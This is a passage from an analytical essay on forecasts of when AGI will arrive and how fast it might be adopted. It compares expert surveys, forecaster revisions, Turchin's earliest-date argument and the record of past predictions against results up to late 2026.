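| Samotsvety, as listed in 2026 | A small group | A system passes a hard Turing test (2023 definition) | Not listed | 28% by 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Six forecasters | AI beats top experts at virtually every task | Around the end of 2027 | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

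According to the scorecard, expert medians fell from about 2060 to about 2033 in six years, but this compares researchers' forecasts with those of Metaculus users. Forecasts in expert surveys have moved much less. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) found that experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013 gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. In 2026, the institute's experts gave a similar date, though for a different definition.

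### How the wording changes the answer

Grace and colleagues asked another 774 researchers in the same survey when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later than the forecast for every task. This makes little sense, because machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later.

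Both questions required machines to be better and cheaper than people at everything, although *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the earlier date as referring to most professions at the level of a typical human. A difference in standards therefore does not explain the gap. Grace and colleagues point to other differences. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The researchers who answered about occupations had also just given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop staff and AI researchers, and named a job that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job first probably leads people to give a later date.

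The form of the question affected the answers, even for the same event and the same kind of expert. When researchers had to name the year in which the chance would reach 50% for every task, their answers put it 17 years away, in 2040. When they instead estimated the chance by certain fixed years, their answers put the 50% point 34 years away, in 2057.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends a range instead of a single year, with a 20% chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This summarizes the survey more fairly, but a 55-year range is little help for planning.

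The Forecasting Research Institute has a different problem, because it asks panelists to predict each other's opinions. In an earlier survey, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The institute first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then changed the wording after criticism, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*. These differ because an expert who is certain that progress will be slow may still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. The question about AGI has a similar weakness, since the arguments over GPT-6 Astra suggest that experts could disagree for years about whether a system qualifies.

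### The forecasts of November 2026

Several forecasters moved their dates earlier because METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI itself. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of an effect that large by November had been less than 4%.

They then projected the trend in several ways. Extending recent progress in a straight line gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Projecting staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. When Lifland and colleagues keep only the runs of their model that match METR's estimate, the median is February 2027. These dates are fairly close, but their agreement is weaker support than it looks because the methods rely heavily on evidence about one company.

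Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that faster AI research is not evidence that AI will soon beat experts in every field. AI researchers can get new data by running experiments on a computer, but to become the best hospital manager, an AI might need data that only hospitals can supply, which could take years to collect. METR's report has no bearing on how quickly AI could get such data. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of the acceleration in AI research.

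The same disagreement appeared before METR's report. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions (2026)* describes interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. Company researchers see new systems earlier, but they also have a professional stake in rapid progress.

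Some people outside the companies have changed their minds too. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dwarkesh Patel, who in December 2025 expected AGI within a decade or two, now expects superintelligence by 2030. It also notes that many sceptics remain.

The AI Futures Project's dates have moved in both directions. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, described superhuman AI arriving in 2027. They later explained that 2027 was their most likely single year and that their medians were later. For example, if 2027 has a 15% chance and every other year has less, 2027 is the most likely year even if AGI will probably come after it.

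In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates slightly earlier again that August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). It is reasonable to revise a forecast when the evidence changes, but revisions this large show that the latest date should not be taken as accurate to the year.

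### Turchin's argument for the earliest date

In *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*, Turchin (2021) argues that people who plan for the risks of AI should use the earliest plausible date for AGI rather than the median. An engineer similarly needs to know how soon a bridge might collapse, rather than the average time until it does. If safety researchers aim to finish by the median date, they have a 50% chance of finishing too late.

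Turchin estimated a 10% chance of "Dangerous AI" before 2030. One form of it would act independently, probably on the internet, and do most human tasks better than people. He expected such AI to depend on powerful world models and language processing, and suggested estimating its arrival by tracking progress in both. This form resembles the two-ability definition with a high standard of competence added. But the 10% covers more than AGI, because Dangerous AI also includes systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction, and states that run on AI.

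He offered five lines of evidence, which he called partly independent:

- **Hardware.** Turchin expected AI researchers to have as much computing power as a human brain during the 2020s. Computing power has grown enormously since he wrote, but estimates of the brain's power vary widely, and having the hardware is not the same as knowing how to use it.
- **Neural networks.** He projected the growth in their size and performance to reach roughly human level around 2025. This was partly right. In 2025 general models reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, but the best agent completed only 2.5% of projects on the Remote Labor Index.
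- **Expert surveys.** An earlier survey by Grace implied that the chance of human-level AI grew by about 1.25 percentage points a year, reaching almost 15% before 2030. The 2023 survey, with a 10% chance by 2027, is consistent with this. But experts base their answers partly on hardware and neural networks, so the surveys partly repeat the evidence above.
- **Long-run growth.** Some models of history use a curve such as c/(T − t), which rises ever faster as the year t approaches T. Turchin reports that several such models give a T of around 2025 to 2030. But the curve becomes infinite at T, which no real economy can do, so growth has to depart from it beforehand, and the curve gives no clue to what happens instead.
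- **Anthropic reasoning**, which has nothing to do with the company. If the number of people who study AI doubles every five to ten years, about half of all those who ever study it will do so in the last five to ten years before the research ends. Someone who could equally well be any of them should therefore expect the end fairly soon. But a researcher in 1990 could have reasoned in the same way and been wrong, and the argument uses no information about what AI can do.

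The evidence from neural networks is the strongest because it comes from the systems themselves. The last two lines of evidence add very little. Even so, 10% no longer looks high. Metaculus users gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029.

Forecasts of early dates are difficult to test. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger suggested that a "robotic brain" with some language ability could appear by 2024, and cited a survey in which about 10% of researchers expected human-level AI by 2023. Human-level AI did not arrive in 2023, but something with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen, so its absence is only weak evidence against the forecast. They used "mature AI" to mean AI that has taken over the Earth, rather than AI that is ready for ordinary use, and placed it around 2100.

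The bridge comparison also leaves out the cost of preparing. If p is the chance that AGI arrives before a given date, L is the loss from being unprepared and C is the cost of preparation, preparing by that date is worthwhile when:

p × L > C

A 10% chance of losing £1 billion justifies spending up to £100 million. Without such a comparison, the argument would always favour an earlier date, because there is some chance that AGI will come sooner than any date chosen. Turchin calculated a 0.003% chance that it would arrive the next day, and conceded that little could be done about that. His argument is a good reason to start slow safety work early, but not to expect AGI early, and he did not claim that it was.

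### The record of past forecasts

Early AI researchers were far too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Some recent predictions have also failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows 11 prominent predictions, five of which had been settled by September 2026. One was right: that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Four were wrong: that radiologists would become obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that agents would join the workforce that year. The site chooses the loudest predictions, so its sample probably favours bold ones.

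Forecasts from the past two years have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results.

| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
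| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

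Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what the leaders expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months. He argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but he also counts his own errors.

Todd attributes part of his error to how he read test scores. He treated a rise from 2% to 4% as small, but on a steady exponential trend it is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. He also guessed that progress would slow towards its pre-2024 rate, but it did not.

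Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that one group's median forecasts for five tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. Half of that group expected human-level AI by 2030, far sooner than most researchers do. This fits Todd's finding, since people who expected fast progress were closer to the truth.

Most forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026. Three of the four failed predictions in the AI Forecast Ledger were about work, which AI changed less than they implied. Recent forecasts have therefore tended to underestimate how fast AI's abilities would grow, though the boldest ones have overestimated how fast it would change jobs. AI revenue, however, was higher than almost anyone expected.

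Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds a similar pattern in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Its technical predictions held up, but its political and cultural ones mostly did not. Dominance depends on politics, business and culture as well as technology, so when AGI will become dominant is harder to forecast than when it will arrive.

### How long adoption might take

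*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the main argument for a long gap between AGI's arrival and its dominance. It separates inventing a method from developing useful products and getting people to adopt them, and argues that adoption can go only as fast as people, organisations and laws change. When factories adopted electricity, for example, owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came from rearranging factories around many small motors and retraining workers, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too, even if the models improve quickly.

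The usual reply is that an independent AI could help companies adopt it, unlike electricity, which could not redesign a factory. An agent can read a company's manuals, write software to connect its old systems, move its records and answer the staff's questions. It can also use existing programs through their on-screen interfaces, so the company may not have to replace them.

How much this helps depends on what slows adoption. Suppose a company needs 18 months of technical work to adopt a system, then six months to get approval from regulators and insurers. If agents do the technical work ten times faster, the total falls from 24 months to 7.8. If the technical work takes six months and approval takes 18, the total falls only to 18.6 months. The reply is therefore convincing for a software company, which needs few outsiders to agree, and much less so for a hospital.

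Readiness may also come gradually. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 ratings from experienced workers of how well AI did text-based tasks from ordinary jobs. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, AI will succeed at most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. This is probably the most direct evidence about readiness, but work counted as a success if its quality was minimally sufficient. Employers who want excellent work, or cannot check it cheaply, will have to wait longer.

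Cost is less of an obstacle than it was. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling faster than for any other transformative technology in history, and that the share of people who use AI nearly every day had more than doubled (Stewart, 2026). Epoch AI also estimated that the world could soon have nearly two billion AI agents as an upper limit, if they ran on cheap models.

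Generative AI assisted with only about 4% of work hours in November 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected 18% in 2030 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, on which the ratio of use to non-use grows by the same factor each year. That ratio is 0.042 at 4% and 0.22 at 18%. At that pace, AI would assist with half of all work hours in about 2036. If Todd's figure of 5.7% for the end of 2025 measures the same thing, adoption has been faster than forecast so far, and AI would reach half of work hours in about 2034.

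These calculations extrapolate a long way from very few data points. They also count hours in which AI helps a person, so a chatbot that drafts letters counts as much as an agent that runs a department. The dates therefore estimate when general AI might become the most used AI at work, not when independent AI might.

How much time AI saves also depends on who is using it. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed US adults and Anthropic's staff about the tasks that AI suits best. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said AI cut the time for such a task by at least three quarters, compared with 59% at Anthropic. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a gap like this between an organisation built around AI and everyone else. But software work may suit AI better than most jobs, and Anthropic's staff can use models that the public can't.

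More than half of Anthropic's staff think AI could do at least 80% of their current work by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expect this of their own jobs. Anthropic's staff know more about the technology than these workers do, but less about what the workers' jobs involve.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed 560 people between October 2025 and February 2026: 401 members of the public, 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, and 38 forecasters with very accurate records. In every group, the median respondent expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but annual US economic growth of only 2.5%, half a percentage point above the usual medium-term forecast.

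Experts have higher expectations for the longer term, and those expectations are rising. In the institute's survey of April and May 2026, they gave a 70% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as electricity has. Adoption could still be slow, since electricity took decades to transform industry.

The AI Futures Project's forecast is much harder to reconcile with 2.5% growth, but both could hold for a while. AI that could automate all white-collar work might exist in December 2027 while people still did that work in most offices. The disagreement would then be about how long those offices could compete with companies that had switched to AI.
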